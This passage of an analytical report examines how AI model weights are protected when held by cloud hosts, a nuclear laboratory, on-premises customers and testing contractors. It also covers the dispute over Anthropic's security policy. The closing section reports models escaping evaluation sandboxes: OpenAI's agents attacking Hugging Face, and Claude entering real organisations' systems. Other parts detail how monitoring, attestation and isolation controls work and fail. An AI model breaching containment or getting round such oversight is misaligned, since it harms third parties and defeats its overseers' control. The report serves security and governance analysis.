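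Mozilla had planned to do the same in Firefox 63 in October 2018, and test versions had rejected the certificates since 13 August, but that October it postponed the change. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* explains that many popular sites were still using the certificates because their owners either did not know of the deadline, despite DigiCert's efforts to reach them, or were waiting until the last moment. The SSL Store's *Mozilla Pushes Back Symantec Distrust Date* puts the number at more than 1% of the top million sites. Mozilla acknowledged that the delay carried a risk for its users but judged that breaking so many sites would be worse for them. It made the change one release later than planned, in Firefox 64, which Markham had named in July 2017 as a possible version along with Firefox 63.

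Owners who had waited could still replace their certificates for free through DigiCert, according to Wordfence's *Reminder* (2018). Apple had also begun to distrust Symantec's certificates and planned to finish that autumn, so sites that did nothing would soon fail in Safari as well.

Google exempted a small number of independently run and audited subordinate CAs under Symantec's roots. Only Google and Apple remained in the GeoRoot program, so the exemption covered Google's own certificates. Google could make the exemption because those CAs were separate from Symantec's, which let Chrome accept their certificates while rejecting the rest, though the decision looks self-serving. Certisign's certificates were not separated in this way, so its customers had to replace all of them, including the large majority with no known fault.

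Companies that could not replace their certificates in time could set a policy that made Chrome on their own computers accept the old ones, but Google offered this policy only until 1 January 2019.

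## Anthropic's weights in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in a post there, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that selling through these clouds probably breached the company's own security policy. Two people from Anthropic replied that it did not. They and Habryka first disagreed about whom the policy covered, and later about whether a cloud company's own people could take the weights if they tried, which outsiders could not check.

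### How Amazon runs another company's model

On Amazon Bedrock, each developer's model runs in accounts that Amazon's own team owns and the developer cannot enter. An account is a closed-off set of machines, storage and permissions. AWS calls these Model Deployment Accounts and has one for each developer in every region (a group of data centres in one part of the world).

AWS says it copies the developer's software into the accounts, but doesn't mention the weights. A model cannot run without its weights, so the accounts must hold them too, and the machines must have them in memory to answer customers' questions.

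This arrangement limits which of Anthropic's own precautions can work. Anthropic's online history of its security policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes controls that it planned in October 2024 without binding itself to them. Employees would get access to weights only for a limited time, after giving a reason, getting a colleague's approval and confirming with a hardware device. Automated alarms would detect access to the weights, and fake weights would serve as traps for intruders. In an account that Anthropic cannot enter, Amazon would have to run these controls. AWS may give developers reports or rights of inspection that it does not describe to its customers. Without them, Anthropic would be in the same position as Symantec, which could not reach UniCredit's signing machine.

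The same is true of misuse by customers, where the first line of defence is Amazon's own abuse detection.

### Google and Microsoft

Habryka concluded that Google and Microsoft also held copies of the weights. His reasons were that customers could order Claude in many Google Cloud regions and that Microsoft had announced, on the day he published his post, that it would offer Claude on its Foundry service.

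A model's availability on a cloud platform is weaker evidence of where its weights are held than AWS's description is. A cloud company can list a model in its catalogue but pass customers' requests to machines that the developer operates. It can also accept a request in one region and process it in another, so a long list of regions does not prove that each one has a copy of the weights.

| Cloud | Documented | Inferred |
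|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's team owns and runs an account for each developer in each region, and developers cannot enter | Copies of Claude's weights are in every region where customers can order it |
| Google | Customers can order Claude in many regions | Google holds the weights, and its staff operate the machines |
| Microsoft | Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would offer Claude | Microsoft holds the weights in many data centres, and its staff operate the machines |

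Who operates the software matters for daily security but less for Habryka's argument, which starts from the premise that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that supply its computers. Even if Anthropic ran Claude in its own accounts on rented machines, the cloud company would still own the buildings and the machines. The premise is sound unless the chips themselves hide the weights from the machine's owner.

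### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Habryka and Anthropic argued about version 2.2, which was in force from 14 May 2025 until February 2026. It set out AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The third level, ASL-3, applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 consisted of a Deployment Standard, which dealt with misuse by customers, and a Security Standard, which dealt with theft of the weights.

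The Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, teams engaged in corporate espionage, Anthropic's own "internal employees", and state programs that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". It did not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with "state-level resourcing or backing" that can build new attacks using flaws unknown to the software's makers.

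Both halves of ASL-3 ended with a clause requiring Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria". This applied "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment" with different safeguards, so the promise was not limited to Anthropic's own systems. But the clause required only a document, which Anthropic did not have to publish, and did not mention inspecting the partner. The standard separately called for plans to audit the security program, including tests of a sample of its controls, though it did not specify whether the sample had to include controls that a partner ran.

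A footnote to the words "internal employees" divided insider risk by access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic promised strong controls against "basic insider risk", which comes from people without "persistent or time-limited access" to such systems. It excluded "sophisticated insider risk", which comes from people who have standing access or can request it for a limited time. Despite the labels, the definitions depend only on access and not on skill, so a careless engineer with a login to such a system counts as a sophisticated insider.

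Anthropic had widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic described the change as a minor revision. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic said that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's refusals on any subject) was more likely than theft to lead to this. It said the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. With those models, Anthropic was mainly worried that the AI itself would sabotage the company's work, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

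### Habryka's case for a breach

Anthropic's list included corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies that hosted its models. Habryka considered whether either of the policy's exclusions covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft anyway.

He rejected the exclusion for about ten very well-resourced groups because an employee of the host would not need unknown software flaws to reach the machine, and because far more than ten organisations would qualify if companies like Amazon and Google counted. The first reason is weaker than he made it sound. Anthropic described these groups by what they are capable of, not by the method they would choose in a particular case, and Google employs people to find unknown flaws. The three largest cloud companies could plausibly be on a list of ten. But nobody from Anthropic made this defence, so the dispute was about the meaning of "insider".

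He thought it "quite unlikely" that Anthropic had cameras on the machines that ran Claude in ordinary data centres, or access logs that the host could not alter. Even if it had, Anthropic would have little means of checking what the host told it about which machines were where. If a senior executive at the host gave the order, its staff could change the access records, or divert a new copy of Claude to a machine they chose while it was being set up. They could then read the weights out of the machine's memory, because defending a computer against someone with unlimited physical access is extremely difficult.

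Security engineers generally agree that physical access gives an attacker a great advantage. But Habryka was guessing from the number of regions when he said the hosts had taken no special precautions for Claude, and he offered no contract, audit or witness. He also pointed to a paper in which Anthropic had described how to protect a model while it runs. Most of the measures in it were not standard practice in data centres, and he read its framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts did not fully comply. This is suggestive at best, because a company may publish recommendations for many reasons.

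He was more tentative about Microsoft. In a postscript, he wrote that its data centres had a reputation for worse security than Amazon's or Google's, so the new partnership might expose the weights to many ordinary attackers, with no executive involved. That would be a much more serious breach, because nobody disputes that criminal hackers were in scope. He cited only this reputation as evidence and said he was "really not confident".

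Habryka was unsure whether better security at Anthropic would be good for the world, and he did not call the arrangement reckless. He wrote later in the discussion that he cared about "the RSP meaning anything at all". He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two before publishing it.

### Anthropic's two replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, joined the forum to answer. "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments," he wrote, adding that clouds were no exception. He agreed that exempting them would have been a violation. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

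Habryka then asked Clinton whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with their top executives' backing. If so, he wrote, Anthropic was keeping its commitment. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the 14 May update, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added some remarks off the record.

Clinton's two answers are compatible, because Anthropic can apply the same standard on every cloud while that standard leaves out the people in question. But they don't give Habryka the assurance he wanted. He had asked whether the weights were safe from the host, and the public part of Clinton's answer was about what the policy covered.

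In the other reply, a man Habryka called "Holden" wrote openly that the scenario was "out of scope for our RSP", as the last page of the policy made clear, and that this was separate from what Clinton had written about security at the cloud companies. He is almost certainly Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy's next version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. He also doubted the scenario itself, saying he did not think that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable.

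### Who counts as an insider

Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. Karnofsky thought it natural to include anyone with authorised access, and cited a definition by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that such people are hard to guard against in much the same ways whoever employs them, and that the company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted.

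The wording of the policy favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees", and in its changelog it justified the exclusion on the grounds that few "employees" could steal a model. In its list of basic security measures, it put the insider risk program under "Workforce" and the security of vendors under "Supply chain". Habryka also reported that he had asked between five and fifteen people, and several language models, and that none shared Karnofsky's reading. This is less useful evidence, since he chose the people and the models' answers rested on the same wording. Another participant searched *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cites in its policy. The report almost always used "insiders" to mean employees, though one phrase, "e.g., company employees", left room for others.

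Karnofsky had a better argument, based on the policy's purpose. At this level of capability he was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and a theft by Amazon would hardly help them. But the same reasoning would leave corporate espionage teams off the list, since a rival company is just as unlikely to build a biological weapon with a stolen model, and Anthropic had included them.

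Habryka also objected that, on Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic could send its weights to the chief executive of any competitor, who would then count as an insider, and any later theft would fall outside the policy. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could still consider a theft a security incident even if it was out of scope for ASL-3. This answers the charge that Anthropic would be indifferent to such a theft, but the policy still doesn't cover the most obvious people to worry about once the weights are held outside Anthropic.

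The size of the excluded group depends on how one reads Karnofsky's definition. Habryka estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the people he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights, and that insiders at partners would be fewer than those at Anthropic. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", not authorised access to the weights, and data centre staff have such access if they can physically reach the machine. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he was not sure why the footnote was worded differently.

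| Reading of "sophisticated insider" | Who is excluded from the promise | Rough number | A cloud technician with physical access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka's | People at Anthropic with access to the systems | 50 to 100 | Anthropic must protect against them |
| The footnote's words, extended to partners | Anyone, at any company, who can get access to the systems | 2,000 to 3,000 | Excluded |
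| Karnofsky's, after he clarified it | People with authorised access to the weights, at Anthropic or a partner | No figure given, with most of them at Anthropic | Anthropic must protect against them |

These numbers are all estimates. Habryka's two differ by a factor of 20 to 60, and he had no inside knowledge of how many technicians could reach the machines. If 50 to 100 people at Anthropic have access, and Karnofsky was right that the partners have fewer, the total is below 200. Habryka later estimated that "hundreds" of people had both the opportunity and a motive, then said in a footnote that it might be only tens.

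The clarification largely settled the dispute about wording. In his last substantive comment, Karnofsky confirmed that he counted partners' staff with physical access but no authorised access to the weights as attackers whom Anthropic had promised to resist. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was so well protected, and neither could show evidence for his view.

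On Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic's promise does not cover theft ordered by an executive at a host company such as Amazon who has authorised access to the weights, because that executive counts as an insider. The promise still applies if the executive has no such access. It is not public which executives, if any, have it.

### Whether a host would try

Both sides agreed that a theft by a host was unlikely. Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scale of the resulting scandal to that of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which he cited as proof that large companies sometimes do such things.

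On Twitter he gave an example of how a company might be tempted. Suppose that 30% of its market value depends on having the best model, that stealing a rival's weights raises its chance of having the best model by ten percentage points, and that the chance of discovery is 10%. The expected gain is $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$, or 3% of the company's value. If discovery would destroy a share $L$ of that value, the expected loss is $0.1 \times L$, so the expected gain exceeds the expected loss as long as $L$ is below 30%.

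The example shows only that the result depends heavily on the three inputs, none of which anyone has measured. Weights stolen from a rival might not help much, since the thief could not openly sell the model. The calculation also leaves out two large risks: the executives could go to prison, which their shareholders' gains would not make up for, and a cloud company caught copying one customer's property would lose the trust of all the others. Habryka thought the theft looked like a poor bet at the time, but argued that this could change within months.

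Root programs provide a more general reason to discount motive. Mozilla judged subordinate CAs by what their keys could sign, whatever their operators intended. Anthropic similarly listed groups of attackers without considering how badly each wanted Claude. Karnofsky's doubt about motive is a good reason to expect no theft, but it doesn't show that the weights are protected against it.

### The policy in force

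Habryka suggested that Anthropic write an explicit exception for major cloud providers. Failing that, it could replace the word "insider" or at least define it. Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification in the next version. He had also come to doubt that the policy should be so specific, because it was hard to know in advance which details would matter.

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in the next version, 3.0, which it published in February 2026 and has revised several times since. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It has no clause on partners' environments and no list of attackers whom ASL-3 security must stop. Anthropic now uses safety levels only to describe the protections it already has, because it found that listing controls for future models was "overly rigid". According to GovAI, Anthropic mainly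 justified the rewrite by arguing that a developer who slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones. Another reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a costly threshold.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on partners' machines | Anthropic must document how they meet the ASL-3 criteria | No specific rule |
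| Attackers | Named groups, including corporate espionage teams | No list for ASL-3, but protections must stay at least as strong |
| Insiders | A definition that excludes anyone who can get access to the relevant systems | The word appears, without a definition |
| Contracts with hosts | A senior official reviews major ones | The same |
| Vendors' security | Regular review | No specific rule |
| Evidence for the public | Summaries of internal safeguards reports | A Risk Report every three to six months |

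Anthropic's current obligations towards its hosts are therefore general. It has committed to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls", and to publish any changes. Because the commitment refers to protections as they stood, it probably carries over whatever Anthropic was already doing at its partners, along with the uncertainty about whom those protections were meant to stop. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders now appears only in the changelog's record of the 2025 version.

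The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, still reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships "for consistency with this policy". In 2025 the officer could check a contract against a rule on third-party environments and a list of attackers. The policy now contains little to check a contract against except the general promise not to weaken protection.

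For models that could help novices with known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry take precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside applications and software updates. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, it thinks developers would probably need protection close to the fourth of RAND's five security levels. It thinks models that could automate AI research would need protection even against employees and contractors with the highest access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unconditionally while its competitors ignore them.

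According to the recommendations, companies subject to a credible safety regime for the whole industry "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". This applies to Habryka's scenario because Google and Microsoft both develop their own models. Under such a regime, Anthropic could reasonably stop worrying about theft by its hosts. No such regime binds them yet, so by the same reasoning Anthropic should treat them as possible threats until one does.

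### What the Risk Reports add

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must describe the protections for each model covered, including security, and discuss how well they work. It must also follow that description in practice or report noteworthy departures. This duty is stronger than the old one in one respect, because the earlier policy let Anthropic keep its document on partners' environments private.

The first report, which Anthropic published in February 2026, has a section of about two pages on the weights, with an overview and a list of notable controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report has a section of less than a page on weight security, in its part on models that might act against their developers' wishes. The section appears among the measures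 that limit what Claude can do inside the company, so it mainly concerns a threat from the model rather than from a technician at a host.

Any public version of the report will probably contain little detail on hosts. Anthropic lists "organizations with whom we work" among the subjects its redactions protect, and it may also remove material to honour contracts. Since July it has had to disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 people receive the unredacted report and could object if the public text misled readers about partners, but all of them work for Anthropic.

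An outside review is required only if a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions keep readers from judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on its policy, can demand a review at any time. It had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported on failures that Anthropic had disclosed.

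Even a compulsory review might reveal little about the cloud hosts. Anthropic must choose reviewers with experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities, not in inspecting data centres. They would receive the full report and some answers to their questions, and would judge whether its reasoning was sound. The policy does not give them access to Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's machines. Symantec's auditors similarly gave opinions on management's own statement and never visited the partners. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures. That check could establish that the officer had reviewed a contract with a host, but it does not cover whether the host's controls work.

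## Model weights installed in government and customer facilities

Anthropic's partners sell Claude to the public through large commercial clouds, but some developers have also installed weights on machines controlled by a government laboratory or a single customer. OpenAI did this for the American nuclear weapons laboratories in 2025, and Google sells on-premises installation of its Gemini models as a product. According to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, Google was the first to offer a proprietary frontier model this way. OpenAI and Anthropic did not support on-premises installation of their latest models at the time, so OpenAI's agreement with the laboratories looks like a special case.

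### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

OpenAI announced the agreement on 30 January 2025 in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. It would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers there would share the model with colleagues at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two main nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI did not explain Microsoft's role.

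Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), written after a visit to Los Alamos in January 2026, reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to the laboratory in May 2025. The weights were in locked metal briefcases, and armed guards accompanied them. These precautions protected the weights in transit, but their safety after installation depended on Los Alamos.

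Venado is in the laboratory's own computing complex, and Keating describes the computers there as a closed system with no connection to the internet. Scientists send questions to o3 from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT.

At first they used it for many kinds of research. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network and reserved it for national security work, such as studies of how plutonium ages. Keating dates the move to August 2025, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote on 28 August that it had happened "earlier this year". The move cut off several scientific projects, but it should not have surprised OpenAI, because the laboratory had mentioned it when the partnership began.

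For the nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. The promise does not specify who does the reviewing or whether OpenAI can refuse a use. Advising requires much less access than running the system or reading its logs. The cleared researchers may be able to see what scientists ask o3, but OpenAI did not say so in its announcement.

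Neither party's announcement covers the following points:

- which of the laboratory's staff can read or copy the weights, and whether anything prevents them from training the model further;
- whether OpenAI's screening programs run beside the model;
- whether OpenAI may inspect the machine or its logs;
- who decides when to install a newer model, and how OpenAI would get its copy back or confirm that the laboratory had deleted it.

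The lack of published detail is only weak evidence of poor protection, since a nuclear weapons laboratory has good reason not to publish who can access what on a classified network. But it also means outsiders cannot check the arrangement.

Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Keating that AI might help design a high explosive that is less likely to go off by accident. A public chatbot might well refuse to help with that, so a model for weapons scientists may need looser safeguards than the public version. OpenAI has not announced whether the Los Alamos copy has them.

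There was little public news of the installation in 2026. In April, Keating named only o3, although OpenAI has described "advanced reasoning models" on Venado. Los Alamos planned to start two more supercomputers that summer, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and one for less classified science. Keating did not report whether OpenAI's weights would be installed on either.

### Gemini on a server connected to Google

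Google's cloud business offers Gemini on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telephone company KDDI among the early customers. Google Distributed Cloud comes in a version that stays connected to Google and an air-gapped version, which has no outside network connection.

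For the connected version, the customer buys a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia graphics processors, in exactly the configuration that Google has certified. The customer gives Google the machine's identification numbers, and a Google technician visits to install the software. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, which Google last updated in July 2026, Google manages the software and the customer maintains the hardware. (Elsewhere in its documentation Google calls the hardware "Google-managed", which does not fit this division of labour.)

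The customer owns a machine that holds Google's weights, so Google uses confidential computing, which encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. Google states in *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* that the purpose is to protect "model weights and prompt data in use."

The server must also keep proving to Google over the internet that it is running the approved software. Google Cloud says that if this contact fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until contact resumes. A customer who disconnected the server to escape supervision could use the model for about half an hour, provided the shutdown works as Google describes. An ordinary network fault can also trigger the shutdown, so a customer with an unreliable connection may lose the model when it is needed.

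Google could presumably withdraw the model by refusing to renew the contact, though Google does not describe doing so. Symantec had no similar control over UniCredit's signing machine.

The constant contact lets Google see which software is running, but not what people ask it. Google advertises the connected version as a way for customers to keep all their data within their local network. At the platform's launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that customers would get audit logs and tools for detecting harmful content. Customers would therefore be responsible for detecting misuse, including those who intend to misuse the model.

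The only model Google lists for the connected version is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it was already offering on customers' premises in August 2025. Google therefore has less to lose than if it put its newest model on the same servers.

### Gemini without a connection

The air-gapped version cannot use the 30-minute rule. *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how the software reaches an isolated site. Somebody downloads it on a computer with internet access, copies it to an external hard drive or thumb drive, and carries the drive in. At the site they calculate a checksum, a short value that changes if anyone has altered the file, and compare it with the expected one. This check shows that the customer received the right software, but Google cannot use it to find out what happens to the software afterwards.

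Updates take the same route, so a fix for a flaw in the model would protect an isolated site only after someone brought it in and installed it. Google does not say in its general description of the platform whether customers must install updates or how quickly.

According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*, Google or a "trusted partner" may run the system instead of the customer, and the first such partner was Proximus, a Belgian telecommunications company, for Belgium and Luxembourg. Google's control over the weights will differ between sites run by its own staff and sites run by a partner.

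SiliconANGLE reported that the platform supported confidential computing when it launched, so the weights may be encrypted in memory at isolated sites too. In its general description, Google does not explain who holds the keys there, what replaces the constant check over the internet, or how it would take Gemini back from a customer whose contract had ended. Google Cloud staff erase a portable air-gapped device when the customer returns it, but that procedure depends on the return, and Google does not describe it specifically for Gemini.

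In April 2026 another company, the American cloud provider Cirrascale, began offering Gemini in its own data centres, according to its press release in StorageNewsletter, *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). Cirrascale advertises both connected and fully air-gapped installations. In *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, an article that has circulated online, a Cirrascale executive named Driggers says that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware and that it is "completely outside of Google".

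The title of that article is hard to reconcile with Google's documentation, which lists a single-server version that needs a constant connection and an air-gapped platform that needs at least four racks of equipment. Google may have introduced a smaller isolated version for Cirrascale, or the article may have confused the two existing versions. The difference matters because Google can stop a connected server from running Gemini but has described no way to stop an isolated one.

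| | o3 on Venado | Gemini, connected | Gemini, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Los Alamos | Customer maintains the hardware, Google manages the software | Google or a partner |
| Link to the outside | None to the internet | Constant contact with Google | None |
| Barrier between the site's staff and the weights | Not announced | Encrypted memory and remote checks | Probably encrypted memory; no remote checks |
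| Updates | Not announced | Google manages them | Somebody carries them in |
| Withdrawal | Not announced | Model stops after 30 minutes without contact | Google's general description does not cover it |

### What isolation protects and what it hides

Model weights are harder to steal from a machine that is isolated from the internet, or air-gapped, because a remote attacker must get something or somebody inside. But Google Cloud, which sells isolated systems, warns that some advanced groups have been able to break into air-gapped networks since 2005, and it lists insiders, physical tampering and malicious hardware among the remaining risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, likewise argues that classified nuclear networks are not immune.

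Wentz is more worried about the less protected systems around them, where laboratories and AI companies exchange data. A thief who wanted only a company's model might break into one and be mistaken for a spy preparing an attack on the nuclear arsenal. He thinks the prospect of a severe response could deter some thieves, but could also turn a commercial theft into an international crisis. This danger is plausible for shared research systems. It applies less to the copy on Venado, since neither party has announced any connection between that copy and those systems.

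Isolation also protects only the copy that is isolated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's existing copies together face a 2% chance of theft in a year, and that it installs another copy at a site where the chance is 0.1%. If the risks are independent, the chance that somebody steals at least one copy is

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.999 \approx 2.1\%.$$

An ordinary site, where the chance of theft might be 1%, would bring the total to about 3%. Good isolation keeps the increase small, but a new copy cannot reduce the risk to the others, and a thief can still choose the easiest target.

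In exchange, the developer can no longer see how people use the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it had banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do so partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. The article contrasts this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own hardware, and strip of safeguards.

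Installed copies of Gemini and o3 fall between models hosted by the developer and models that anyone can download. Google's encryption is meant to stop customers from altering the model, so they should not be able to remove its trained refusals as they could with a downloaded one. But if the logs stay with the customer, Google may not see a pattern of dangerous questions that it would notice in its own logs. The developer must also rely on the site to report a theft. At a weapons laboratory, the users have clearances and an employer with its own reasons to watch them, so losing outside monitoring probably matters less for ordinary misuse than it would at a private company. The developer still cannot judge whether the laboratory is keeping to the agreed uses.

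A developer can stay involved when its models run on an isolated network, as OpenAI arranged to do in early 2026 when it agreed to provide models on the Pentagon's classified network. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI would supply the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety programs and have cleared engineers work alongside the government. The company would not provide versions without safeguards or put copies on devices in the field. OpenAI argued that these terms made its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons easier to enforce than those in earlier agreements.

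OpenAI was defending a contested deal when it made this claim, and outsiders could not test it. The reasoning is sound, though, because a company that runs its own screening programs can detect a forbidden use without waiting for the customer to report it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's limits on the use of o3 at Los Alamos are harder to enforce unless its staff have similar access there. The laboratory's scientists mostly study and simulate weapons, while the Pentagon might use OpenAI's models to direct them. That difference may justify looser supervision at Los Alamos, but OpenAI has not published the terms outsiders would need to compare the two arrangements.

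## Government institutes and contractors that test frontier models

Los Alamos has a copy of o3 because its scientists wanted to work with the model. Testers want to find out what a model can do, and for most tests they only need to send it tasks and study the results. No public document shows that the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the research organisation METR or the security firm Irregular holds a frontier developer's closed weights. People who compare testers with Symantec's partners often write as if testers did hold the weights. A tester is closer to CrossCert than to UniCredit, which had its own signing key.

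### What the testers can reach

Anthropic names the two institutes and METR among its outside evaluators on its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its voluntary commitments. According to the hub, outside evaluators use API access, meaning their own software sends queries to the model. Anthropic runs its internal evaluations on its own infrastructure. This indicates fairly clearly that the weights stay where they are during an outside test, though it covers only one developer.

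Anthropic also applies a "zero data retention" setting for eligible testers, so that it does not store the content of their tests. This helps testers whose questions are secret, or who do not want the developer to learn them and prepare for the next test. But Anthropic may then have no record if it later wants to know what a tester did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the programs that block requests for help with attacks, because it is a "trusted testing partner". AISI runs its tests in its own research environment, but the models may not be there. It describes the environment as a way of isolating agents, and an agent's software can run on one company's machine while the model directing it runs on another's.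 Anthropic's description of API access suggests that AISI reached Anthropic's models this way.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the American standards agency. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards.

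The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). A model can be tested on a closed network only if someone runs it there, so these tests may well require a copy of the weights inside a secure facility. CAISI would not have to hold that copy, because a developer or its cloud provider could run the model for the government, as OpenAI arranged to do for the Pentagon. If any of the four testers holds weights, it is most likely for classified tests, but nothing public shows that any of them does.

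The announcement of the May agreements, the public basis for CAISI's access, later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Fortune (2026). Copies survive, including one in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. After the incidents described below, Anthropic began discussing a review in which METR would get all the transcripts of the tests and "sampling access to the relevant models", meaning it could draw outputs from them. Transcripts provide more than query access because they show what happened in runs that METR did not conduct. In August 2026, METR reported on how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had behaved during an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It almost certainly needed records from inside OpenAI to do this.

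Developers hire Irregular, a private company with offices in Israel and the United States, to test models before release. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically runs thousands of simulations per assignment, with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Semafor reports that developers switch off safeguards for Irregular's hacking tests.

For its tests with Irregular, Anthropic removed the classifiers and monitoring, but the models kept their safety training. Anthropic also sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. CAISI's phrase "reduced or removed safeguards" could cover either setup.

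| Tester | Query access | Safeguards off | Developer's internal records | Custody of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | Yes, it can disable cyber classifiers | None documented | None documented |
| CAISI | Yes, including unreleased models | Yes, often | None documented | None documented, but classified tests leave the question open |
| METR | Yes, planned for Anthropic's review | Not documented | Transcripts, planned for the same review | None documented |
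| Irregular | Yes, including unreleased models | Yes, for hacking tests | None documented | None documented |

### One contractor and four developers

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Lawfare, this happened during an internal evaluation for which OpenAI's researchers had turned off the classifiers and tried to confine the models to an isolated environment. No outside tester was responsible. The first known failure was the company's own, as it was at Symantec, where the employees' test certificates came to light before CrossCert's.

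Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports the company's review of 141,006 runs from its own hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. All six used an environment provided by Irregular, in which Claude was supposed to find a hidden piece of information by attacking a made-up target. Anthropic's prompt falsely told Claude that it had no internet access.

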